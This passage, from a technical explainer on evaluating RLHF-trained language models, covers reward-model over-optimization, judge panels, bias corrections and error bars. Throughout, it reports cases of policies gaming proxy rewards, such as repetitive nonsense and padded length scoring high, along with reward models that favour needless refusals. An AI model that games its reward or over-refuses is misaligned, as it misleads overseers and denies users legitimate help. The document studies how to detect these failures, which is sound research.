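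Some of the shortfall would occur even without strange responses. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only one point above average on the gold score, because selecting for high proxy scores also selects for positive noise. This effect makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall. The falls that Gao and colleagues observed need another explanation, such as noise with a different distribution or kinds of response that the proxy scores badly wrong.

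*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a response. After long training against a proxy, a model asked for a company that gives back to its community produced text like "ensure quality and quality and quality". The proxy scored it 7.1 and the gold reward model scored it −0.9. The two models' zero points need not match, so the size of that gap means little. The training curves are better evidence, because the proxy score rose throughout while the gold score began to collapse after a few thousand steps. The example is also extreme, since the proxy had only 70 million parameters, against 1.4 billion for the policy and 7 billion for the gold reward model.

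Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, the usual protection against over-optimization, acted much like early stopping. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-K for the same amount of optimization, so the gold score can peak well before a divergence of 10 with one method and after it with another.

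#### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on preference pairs, but they still involve a reward. The optimal policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, so any policy implies a reward of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. Training fits this implied reward to the preference labels.

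Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarization models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, at seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence grew, the win rate first rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted this curve well. With a weak penalty, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. Among models of the same size, the share of preference pairs that the implied reward ordered correctly had little or no relation to the win rate. Good training statistics and the absence of a reward model therefore don't rule out overoptimization.

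#### More data helps slowly

Label noise makes best-of-K performance peak at a smaller K. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-K got worse beyond K = 16 when 25% of the labels were wrong, which is about the rate at which human annotators disagree.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much a larger set of comparisons helps. In their simplified model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold score with standard deviation $s$, and each response is a relevant answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $\kappa$, the gain in gold score can't exceed

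$$s\sqrt{2\min\{\kappa,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit caps how much a policy can improve while staying close to its starting point, and the second caps how good a response $M$ comparisons can identify. Even with $p = 1$, the most generous value, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Once $\kappa$ exceeds about 13, allowing more divergence can't raise the bound for the larger dataset.

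Their experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, growth with $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 57.1% for growth in proportion to $M$. Growth with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to $\sqrt{\log M}$ to choose between them, although the tests on the larger proxies favour $\sqrt{\log M}$. The datasets with more comparisons also had more prompts, from 2 in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, so part of the benefit may come from the variety of prompts. As in the 2022 work, the gold standard was a model, not people.

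The second limit suggests a rough warning sign. The logarithm of any realistic number of comparisons is not much above 20, so a divergence in the hundreds, like the 336 in the previous section, is far more than could be useful with the available labels. A divergence that large does not prove that the policy is worse, because a model can change in ways that don't affect any score.

#### How to notice it

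The evaluator needs a second judge that played no part in training or selection, and scores from both judges at several levels of optimization, such as K = 1, 4, 16 and 64 for best-of-K or several checkpoints for a trained model. When overoptimization occurs, the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's scores stay flat or fall. Plotting each criterion separately is best, because harmlessness may start to fall while helpfulness is still improving. If only the final policy is available, a gap between the judges, such as a win rate of 85% from the training judge and 60% from the second, is a warning but doesn't measure the true value.

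A developer who trains on one reward model and picks the best of ten checkpoints with another has used both to produce the final model, though the selection step can be easy to overlook. The second reward model may also share the first one's errors, even when the developer trained it separately.

### Reward models that differ only in their random seed

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much a reward model's scores depend on chance. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per size. These 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preference pairs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage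 points.

For both summarization and helpful dialogue, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time, at every model size. This alone is weak evidence of a problem, because several of the 16 responses may be about equally good. More worryingly, reward models with other pretraining seeds scored the selected responses significantly lower than the model that had selected them. Reward models with the same pretraining seed gave scores closer to the selecting model's inflated estimate. The gap remained in the larger models.

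Different reward models can fit the same preference data. For example, if careful answers in the training data also tend to be long, one model may reward care and another length, and both will rank most test pairs correctly. A policy that learns to write long, careless answers will then score low on the first model and high on the second. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of the policy's responses increasingly diverged during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

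*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* used two reward models trained on separate halves of the preference data, one to guide training and one to judge the policy. A gap opened between their scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models were pretrained on the same data, so the gap may have understated the problem.

An evaluator can repeat the test on a small scale with two or more reward models that have similar accuracy and, if possible, different pretraining. The evaluator measures how often the models agree on which of two responses to the same prompt is better, first for pairs of reference responses and then for pairs of policy responses. If they agree on 80% of the reference pairs but 62% of the policy pairs, the policy is producing responses that the preference data don't clearly rank, and a win rate from one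 of those models depends partly on its random seed. Models also agree less on pairs of nearly equal quality, so it helps to compare reference and policy pairs with similar score gaps. Averaging several reward models reduces the effect of the seed, but it can't correct an error that all of them share.

### Preferences for length, format and refusals

The reward models in the same experiments often shared errors. When every reward model in a group rewarded the same flaw, optimization amplified it. Models tuned for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, models tuned for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

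In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute such habits to compression. Training reduces everything that people care about to one score, and the features that survive are often ones a policy can produce more easily than better reasoning, such as length, polite phrasing, tidy formatting or agreement with the user. The paper is a survey, so this explanation organizes other people's findings and is not a measurement, but it fits what Eisenstein and colleagues saw.

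A modest preference for length can produce a high win rate. Suppose a judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and it adds half a point to a response's score for every 100 words. A policy that writes 200 words more than the reference model, with no other difference, scores one point higher and wins 73% of the time. If the reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness all have this preference, the policy wins 73% on each criterion. The worst-criterion win rate (B) is then also 73%, so it gives no protection against an error that raises the win rate on every criterion.

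Correcting for length is useful but incomplete. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the relation between divergence and win rate changed, but overoptimization remained and may even have got worse. They also found that length alone predicted a trained policy's implied reward best in the smallest models and under tight limits on divergence, so a small divergence does not rule out length effects. In best-of-K, Ichihara and colleagues found that a simple adjustment for response length worked as well as or better than more elaborate corrections. Length probably accounts for much of the exploitable error there, though certainly not all.

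To estimate the effect in an evaluation, fit a line to the score differences:

$$d_{ig} = a_g + b_g\,(\text{length}_i - \text{length}_i^0).$$

The intercept $a_g$ estimates the policy's advantage on criterion $g$ when both responses have the same length. If the average difference is 1.0 point, the policy writes 200 more words on average, and the slope is 0.4 points per 100 words, the intercept is 0.2 points. This adjustment can overcorrect, because some answers are longer for a good reason. Editing responses directly gives more convincing evidence. The evaluator can pad a response with sentences that add nothing, or turn a paragraph into a bulleted list, and check whether the score rises.

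Refusals need a separate test because a harmlessness reward model can give high scores to refusals of innocent questions, as in the earlier yogurt example. Evaluators can measure how often this happens with a set of plainly harmless prompts, each paired with a good answer and a polite refusal. If the policy refuses more often than the reference model, they should also report the harmlessness win rate without refusals.

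Some of a reward model's preferences have nothing to do with quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes questions with many equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score on these questions depends on whether every correct answer is rated above every wrong one, and on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. A 4-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series scored 96.6 on telling relevant answers from irrelevant ones but only 67.4 on these questions. If a reward model rates "red" above "green", a policy can learn to answer "red" every time and score higher without giving better answers.

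A judge's outlook on contested moral or political questions is harder to detect. Wang and colleagues note that reward models merge many people's values into one score, and that when a language model supplies the labels, the reward model inherits that model's blind spots. Benchmarks may miss this. The safety part of *RewardBench 2* is deliberately conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do, so a score of 97 on it is weak evidence of how a judge handles disputed cases. To test for an outlook, an evaluator can write pairs of responses that defend opposite sides with equal care and at equal length. If one side scores higher in most pairs, the judge favours that side, and users on the other side may be the worst-served group without any result showing it.

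### The weighting inside an overall score

Many reward models return one score for overall quality. Someone had to decide how much each criterion counted towards it, usually the annotators or whoever wrote their instructions. In the simplest case, all the annotators add up the criteria with the same weights $w^*$, and the reward model learns

$$r(x,y) = \sum_g w_g^*\, r_g(x,y) + C(x).$$

Any win rate computed from this score applies only to the single weighting $w^*$. For policies P and Q from the discussion of unknown weights, P leads if the annotators gave helpfulness more than a third of the weight, and Q leads if they gave it less, but we cannot tell from the score where the lead changes. Using more prompts or a more accurate reward model does not help, because the reward model still gives only a combined score, not a separate one for each criterion.

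Disagreement among annotators makes this worse. Suppose 70% look only at helpfulness and 30% only at harmlessness. In one pair of responses, X is much more helpful than Y and slightly less harmless. In another, X is slightly more helpful and far less harmless. In both cases 70% of annotators choose X, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives X the same lead of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ points, although X gives up much more harmlessness in the second pair. The overall score then doesn't even correspond to an average weighting of the two criteria.

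An evaluator with separate criterion scores can estimate the hidden weighting by regressing the overall score differences on the criterion score differences. Coefficients of 1.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness would mean weights of 0.7 and 0.3, in the units of those criterion scores. If the fit is poor, the overall score contains something the criteria leave out, possibly length. In either case, an overall score can check only one weighting, so a claim about every plausible weighting needs a separate score for each criterion.

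### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers often justify a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, meaning the share of prompts on which it gives the better response the highest score. Accuracy can miss rare errors that matter a great deal when the reward model is used to pick the best of many responses. For example, a reward model might order all normal responses correctly but give its highest scores to repetitive nonsense, which makes up 1% of the reference model's responses. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one nonsensical and one normal response, so its accuracy would be about 98%. Yet best-of-4 would select nonsense on 4% of prompts, and best-of-64 on 47%.

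Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the result of optimization. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed, and let each in turn serve as the gold standard for the other nine. For every pair they calculated the share of the possible gain that the proxy delivered:

$$\frac{\text{gold score after optimizing the proxy} - \text{starting gold score}}{\text{gold score after optimizing the gold model} - \text{starting gold score}}.$$

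If optimizing the gold reward model would gain 2 points and optimizing the proxy gains 1.2, the proxy's share of the possible gain is 60%. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-K and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different results. Under best-of-K, accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results on maths, compared with only 0.29 for accuracy on chat prompts. Under PPO, even accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with results on maths. Wen and colleagues predicted results better by testing each reward model on more responses per prompt. However, their proxies differed only through randomly reversed labels, while real reward models also differ in size, data and systematic bias.

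Results with real reward models depend on which ones are compared. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between the leading models' scores on the original RewardBench and their results in training. *RM-Bench* (2024) reported that higher scores on its own benchmark went with better best-of-K results in code and maths. In the largest of these comparisons, Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the *RewardBench 2* score and the average result. The models ranged from poor to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Most of the tasks had answers that could be checked, and the result is not evidence about the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

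Malik and colleagues found a weaker relation between benchmark scores and policy quality in reinforcement learning, where they trained the same policy with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used for the policy. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores failed to help. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the model as it is.

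A benchmark average also contains a fixed weighting. *RewardBench 2* gives its six parts equal weight, and these two judges come out almost level:

| Part | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 78.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 37.2 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 70.0 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 95.8 | 89.5 |
| Relevance | 95.4 | 86.2 |
| Equally good answers | 83.2 | 83.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 76.5 |

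The judge with the lower average leads on four of the six parts. Someone evaluating truthfulness would probably choose Claude Opus 4, and someone evaluating harmlessness would choose the other judge, so the score on the part that matches the criterion is more useful than the average.

Different accuracies on different criteria can also distort a worst-case result. If a judge is right with probability $a$, whichever response is better, then a true win rate of $W$ becomes

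$$aW + (1-a)(1-W).$$

Suppose the true win rates are 45% on helpfulness and 40% on harmlessness, and the judge is right 95% of the time on helpfulness and 70% of the time on harmlessness. The measured win rates are then 45.5% and 46%. Formula B would pick helpfulness as the worst criterion, although the larger loss is on harmlessness. Random errors pull every win rate towards 50%, so both losses and gains look smaller than they are.

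### When a single reward model is good enough

A reward model takes little compute to run and has to score each response only once. The evaluator can then reuse the scores for every weighting on a grid, every formula and every tie rule. With fixed parameters and settings, the model will give a response the same score next year, so the evaluator can compare successive versions of a policy fairly. It scores each response separately, so the order of presentation has no effect. People and prompted language models are weaker on most of these points.

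A single reward model can also be accurate enough. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose before it fell, so a proxy is informative about small changes. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained agreed closely on data like their training data. A single reward model with a score for each criterion is often a sensible choice for comparing two nearby checkpoints, or for comparing best-of-4 with the reference model on familiar prompts, provided that it did not select the responses. It is also useful for finding bad versions before anyone pays for a better evaluation.

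What would justify relying on it for a final result is a check on the actual comparison. The evaluator draws a random sample of prompts, shows people the policy's response and the reference response without saying which is which, and asks for a verdict on each criterion. The disagreements should then be split by which model the judge favoured. Suppose the reward model gives the policy 140 wins on 200 prompts, or 70%:

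| Reward model's verdict | Prompts | People agree | People disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy wins | 140 | 98 | 42 |
| Reference wins | 60 | 54 | 6 |

People agree with 152 of the 200 verdicts, or 76%, a rate many evaluators would accept. But people prefer the policy's response on only 98 + 6 = 104 prompts, or 52%, so almost all of its advantage comes from errors in its favour. If the two kinds of disagreement had been about equally common, the win rate would have stayed about the same. The sample should include enough of the highest-scoring responses, where optimization concentrates the errors, and the evaluator needs to repeat the check whenever the policy moves much further from the reference model.

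## Assembling and checking several judges

When a reward model has shaped the policy, or has failed a check against people, the evaluator needs other judges. A workable procedure is:

1. Keep at least one judge out of everything that shaped the policy, including the choice of checkpoints and of best-of-K responses.
2. Choose judges with different base models and different preference data.
3. If a prompted language model is a judge, ask it about one criterion per call.
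4. Have people label a random sample of the actual comparisons on every criterion, and count each judge's errors in both directions.
5. Before seeing any results, decide how to combine the judges within each criterion and then how to combine the criteria.

### How much extra judges add

Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus an error. If every judge's error has variance $s^2$ and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ judges has error variance

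$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

The table gives the share of a single judge's error variance that remains after averaging:

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 64% |
| No limit | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Two judges with a correlation of 0.2 do as well as any number of judges with a correlation of 0.6. Adding one judge with different weaknesses therefore helps more than adding several similar ones.

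In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) restate the formula as an effective number of judges, $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. Five judges at $\rho = 0.6$ count as 1.5 independent ones. A panel of four real judges in their experiments also counted as about 1.5, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.56. They cite a similar result from Kohli's *Nine judges, two effective votes* (2026).

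The figure of 1.5 is uncertain because Afrin and Shihab had no true quality scores in that experiment and used a held-out judge's scores instead. Random noise in the held-out judge's scores becomes part of every panel judge's measured error, which makes the panel look more correlated than it is. Any bias the held-out judge shares with the panel cancels out of the measured errors, which makes the panel look less correlated than it is.

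Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) give a more encouraging result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They assume that $n$ reward models are drawn independently from a distribution, that all scores are bounded, and that the distribution's average score for each response equals the true reward. If a developer averages the $n$ models and finds the optimal policy for that average at a fixed KL penalty, the policy's expected true reward approaches the best achievable at that penalty as $n$ grows. The shortfall is $O(n^{-1/2})$, so quadrupling the number of reward models roughly halves the bound on it.

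This doesn't contradict the correlation formula. We can write each reward model's score as

$$r_i = r^* + c + u_i,$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $c$ is an error that all the models share, and $u_i$ is an error specific to model $i$. Averaging removes the $u_i$ and leaves $c$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume that $c$ is zero, and they leave systematic bias to future work. Their example of independent draws is a set of repeated training runs, but the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained with different seeds still shared several flaws. More runs of that kind would converge on the wrong reward.

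Averaging also has to compete with selection. When a panel picks the best of K responses, Afrin and Shihab bound how much worse its choice is, on average, than the best response available:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss in quality}] \le 2\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

For normally distributed errors, $v$ is the error variance of the panel's average. Increasing the panel from one judge to five at $\rho = 0.6$ multiplies this bound by 0.82, but raising K from 16 to 64 multiplies it by 1.22, which cancels the improvement.

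Afrin and Shihab tested panels on school maths problems, where they could check the answers. They formed every possible panel from five judges and had each panel choose among up to 32 responses from a small language model. With 32 responses, averaging all five judges' scores led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The five-judge panel chose a correct answer on only 10% of the test prompts, although one was available on about 37%. Its scores overstated the quality of the chosen response less than a single judge's scores did.

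### Agreement among judges can hide a shared error

It is tempting to treat agreement among the judges as evidence that they are right. Imagine two panels of five judges. In one, each judge has an error variance of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.9. In the other, each has an error variance of 0.1 and the errors are independent. The expected spread of scores within a panel is

$$s^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{k-1}{k},$$

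which is 0.08 for both. Yet the average score has an error variance of 0.92 in the correlated panel and 0.02 in the independent one.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the panel's scores can detect a bias that every judge shares. Suppose every judge adds a point to any response with bullet points. The scores would be the same if bullet points really made a response one point better, so nothing calculated from them can distinguish the two cases. The evaluator needs outside evidence, such as human labels or answers that a program can check.

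Another language model is a weaker substitute. Afrin and Shihab found that the scores of two held-out judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, switching the standard from one held-out judge to the other could reverse a conclusion about which panel is better.

### Checking each judge against people

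The check against people's verdicts described in the previous section should include some pairs that at least two people label independently. If they agree on only 75% of these pairs, a judge that agrees with one of them 75% of the time may be as good as a second person.

The check should compare responses to the same prompt. Afrin and Shihab describe an audit by Landesberg (2026) of best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts. In that audit, the overall correlation between a judge's scores and the labels used to check them badly overstated how well the judge could choose between responses. A judge can get a high overall correlation by giving higher scores on prompts that usually get better responses, which doesn't help it choose the best response to any one prompt.

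Using a separate call for each criterion matters for a similar reason. A language model that has just rated a response as very helpful may also rate it as more truthful than it otherwise would. This would make the criteria look more closely related than they are and could inflate D, the all-criteria win rate. Separate calls don't rule out this effect, but the evaluator can judge a few hundred pairs both with separate calls and with one combined call, and see whether the correlation between criteria changes.

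The check also helps detect a judge that favours related models. Afrin and Shihab cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) as a reason not to assume that a held-out judge is independent. If a judge shares a base model with the policy but not with the reference model, the evaluator should look at the judge's errors on pairs where people prefer the reference. A judge that is right on 95% of the policy's true wins but only 55% of the reference's true wins is seriously biased towards the policy. The safest remedy is to leave that judge out of the main result and report its results separately.

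### Correcting for judge errors

As the previous section showed, unequal accuracy can make the evaluator pick the wrong criterion as the worst one. The formula given there for an imperfect judge's win rate produces these figures:

| Criterion | True win rate | Judge accuracy | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 70% | 60% | 54% |
| Harmlessness | 58% | 90% | 56.4% |

Harmlessness is the policy's weaker criterion, but B, the worst-criterion win rate, would be 54% and would point to helpfulness. If $m$ is the measured win rate and $a$ is the judge's accuracy, solving the formula for the true win rate gives

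$$W = \frac{m + a - 1}{2a - 1}.$$

For helpfulness this is (0.54 + 0.60 − 1)/0.20 = 0.70, and for harmlessness it is (0.564 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 0.58. The correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate whether the policy's response or the reference response is better. It also assumes that there are no ties and that the accuracy measured on the labelled sample holds for the rest of the test set.

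When the errors favour one side, this correction can do more harm than good. In the 200-prompt check at the end of the previous section, the reward model gave the policy a 70% win rate and agreed with people on 76% of prompts. The formula turns this into a true win rate of 88%, but people preferred the policy on only 52%. The evaluator should therefore measure two accuracies. Let $a_1$ be the judge's accuracy when people prefer the policy and $a_0$ its accuracy when they prefer the reference. Then

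$$W = \frac{m + a_0 - 1}{a_1 + a_0 - 1}.$$

In that check, $a_1$ is 98/104, or 94%, and $a_0$ is 54/96, or 56%. The corrected win rate is 52%, as it should be.

When a judge is inaccurate, the denominator is small, so a small error in the measured accuracy can change the result of either version a lot. With 200 human labels, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Moving the accuracy by one standard error in either direction gives a corrected helpfulness win rate between 65% and 81%. For a judge with 90% accuracy on harmlessness, the same calculation gives a range of 57.6% to 58.4%.

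A simpler method avoids the division. The evaluator takes the human win rate on the labelled sample, subtracts the judge's win rate on the same sample, and adds the difference to the judge's win rate on the full test set. In the 200-prompt check the difference is −18 points. If the judge gives the policy 69% on 5,000 further prompts, the estimate is 51%. This works even if the errors favour one side, as long as the labelled prompts are a random sample of the full set.

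The judge's accuracy determines how many human labels this approach can save. Suppose the true win rate is near 50%, the judge errs equally often in both directions, and judge verdicts are free. If the evaluator adds the best fraction of the difference instead of all of it, the share of human labels still needed for the same precision is

$$1 - (2a-1)^2.$$

A mediocre judge saves few labels. If an evaluation needs 1,000 labels per criterion without a judge, it needs 840 with a judge that is right 70% of the time, 640 at 80%, and 360 at 90%. Guaranteeing a limit on the worst errors takes far more data. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of responses to try to certify a limit on how much their panels could overstate quality on the maths task, but the limit was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful one would have required about 100,000 pairs.

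### Combining judges, then criteria

Several judges on several criteria produce a table of win rates, and the order in which the evaluator combines them matters. These figures are invented:

| Criterion | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 62% | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| Harmlessness | 56% | 44% | 59% | 53% |

Averaging the judges' figures for each criterion and then taking the lower average gives 53%. Averaging the two criteria for each judge and then taking the lowest average gives 51%. Taking the lowest single figure in the table gives 44%.

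Taking the minimum over criteria addresses uncertainty about how much each criterion should count. Even with perfect measurements, some users would care mostly about harmlessness, and the minimum protects them. The minimum over judges is for uncertainty about measurement, since the harmlessness win rate has one true value and the three judges estimate it imperfectly. More human labels can show which judge is closest, but not how much harmlessness should count.

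The 44% therefore combines the least favourable user with the least favourable judge, and a reader can't tell which of them made it low. It may also be low by chance. If five judges' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the lowest of their win rates will be about 3.5 points too low on average.

For the main result, it usually makes sense to average the judges that passed the human check, then apply the chosen worst-case formula across criteria. More elaborate rules for combining judges have little support so far. In the maths experiment, Afrin and Shihab compared the plain average with the minimum over judges, a penalty for disagreement, weights based on correlated errors and other rules. None chose correct answers detectably more or less often than the plain average, but with only 120 test prompts, the experiment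 could have missed real differences.

A minimum over judges is still useful as a second figure when wrongly approving a policy would have serious consequences. It can also be the right main rule when each judge checks for a different kind of failure. For example, one judge might check medical advice for dangerous doses and another for missing warnings. These are separate criteria, though, and it would be clearer to name them as such.

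The evaluator has to combine the judges on each prompt, because several of the formulas can't be computed from a table of win rates. A majority vote on each criterion is enough for B and D. The worst-weighting win rate (C) needs the sizes of the differences, so the judges' scores must first be put on a common scale. Any correction for accuracy should use the errors of the combined verdict. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, but the gain is smaller when the judges are correlated.

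### When no judge on the panel may be right

An average or minimum over a panel covers only the judges in it, and the true reward may resemble none of them. Liu and colleagues take the worst case over a much larger set, which contains every reward whose correlation with the proxy, measured on the reference model's responses, equals a chosen value.

To compute it, we normalize the proxy to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses. Let $m$ now be the policy's average normalized score, and let $c$ be the assumed correlation with the true reward. We also need to know how far the policy has moved, which Liu and colleagues measure with the chi-squared divergence:

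$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

The smallest possible gain in true reward over the reference model is then

$$c\,m - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}.$$

The unit is the standard deviation of the true reward over the reference model's responses. A positive value means the policy improves on the reference model under every reward in the set.

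For best-of-K, the divergence is $(K-1)^2/(2K-1)$ if there are no ties, so the calculation needs no further training. If the proxy scores for a prompt are normally distributed, the results are:

| K | Average proxy score, $m$ | $\chi^2$ | Smallest gain if $c = 0.6$ | Correlation needed to guarantee a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | +0.24 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | −0.57 | 0.76 |
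| 64 | 2.34 | 31.25 | −2.65 | 0.91 |

If the true reward increased linearly with the proxy, apart from independent noise, the gain at K = 16 would be 1.06. The worst case is much lower because the set includes rewards that rise with the proxy over most responses and then fall steeply at the highest proxy scores. Some of these rewards are implausible, but the same kind of failure produced the repetitive nonsense in the previous section, which got very high proxy scores.

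For a trained policy, Liu and colleagues estimate the divergence with a classifier that tells the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. This estimate can miss rare behaviour. They chose the correlation by training policies at several values and keeping the value that gave the best worst-case result. An evaluator should instead estimate the correlation from human scores of reference responses before looking at the policy's results. If the policy scores above average on the proxy, assuming a higher correlation always makes the worst case look better.

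The paper's language-model experiment used a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward, at an assumed correlation of 0.4. The experiment compared the paper's own method, Max-Min, with an ensemble of reward models and with ORPO, which penalises movement away from the reference policy.

| Policy | Proxy score | True score | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
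| Reference | −0.29 | 15.97 | 0 |
| ORPO | −0.23 | 16.51 | −1.84 |
| Max-Min | −0.21 | 16.32 | −0.10 |
| Ensemble | −0.17 | 16.12 | lower than Max-Min |

The ensemble had the highest proxy score and the smallest true improvement. Max-Min had the best worst case, but even for Max-Min the calculation does not guarantee an improvement over the reference model, and ORPO scored higher on the true reward. This is a normal tradeoff for robustness, and whether to accept it depends on how far the evaluator trusts the proxy.

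Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, limit the judge's errors more directly. They assume that each of its preference probabilities is off by no more than a fixed amount, such as 7.5 percentage points. Their stress curve then follows a policy's loss as the judge changes from ideal to worst:

- At the start of the curve, an ideal judge gives the true preference probability for every pair of responses.
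- At the end, a worst-case judge has moved each observed probability by the full 7.5 points in whichever direction raises the policy's loss.
- A point 30% of the way along uses 70% of the ideal probability and 30% of the worst one.

The loss is low when the policy's implied reward predicts the judge's preferences. For a fixed policy, the curve is a straight line, so its two endpoints determine it. Li and colleagues tested this on synthetic preferences, where they knew the ideal judge and each prompt had 12 fixed responses. They compared ordinary training with training that penalises large differences in implied reward.

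| Training | Loss, ideal judge | Loss, worst judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6923 | 0.6960 |
| Robust | 0.6931 | 0.6932 |
| KL penalty | 0.6930 | 0.6933 |

The ordinary policy is better near the ideal judge, and the robust one becomes better about 23% of the way along the curve. The lines cross at 42% if the judge's errors are limited to 5 points, and at 9% if they are limited to 10. However, a policy identical to the reference model has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.6931$ under every judge, so the robust policy's curve seems to be flat mostly because the policy hardly changed from the reference model. A well-tuned KL penalty gave almost the same result. Evaluators who plot such a curve should include the reference model as a third line.

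The ideal judge is unknown outside a synthetic test, but a simpler version of the calculation works for win rates. If each of a judge's preference probabilities may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst case lowers the policy's chance of winning on every prompt, and therefore its win rate, by $\varepsilon$. A win rate of 58% therefore stays above 50% as long as the judge's average error in the policy's favour is below 8 points. In the 200-prompt check, that error was 18 points.

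## Sample size, error bars and tests for a worst-case result

Judge errors are one reason to doubt a win rate of 58%. Chance is another, since a different set of prompts would have given a different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger population of possible prompts. The standard error then measures how far a result typically falls from the one that the whole population would give:

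$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{n}}.$$

For a win rate $W$ near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points at $n$ = 1,000 prompts, so a 95% interval extends about 3.1 points each way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. With 50 prompts, as in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment, the standard error is 7.1 points.

The formula assumes that every prompt is a win or a loss. If ties count as half a win, the standard error is instead the standard deviation of the per-prompt results (1, 0.5 or 0) divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Nearly half of the honesty comparisons by Vári-Kakas and colleagues were ties. With that many ties, the standard error at 1,000 prompts is 1.1 points instead of 1.6.

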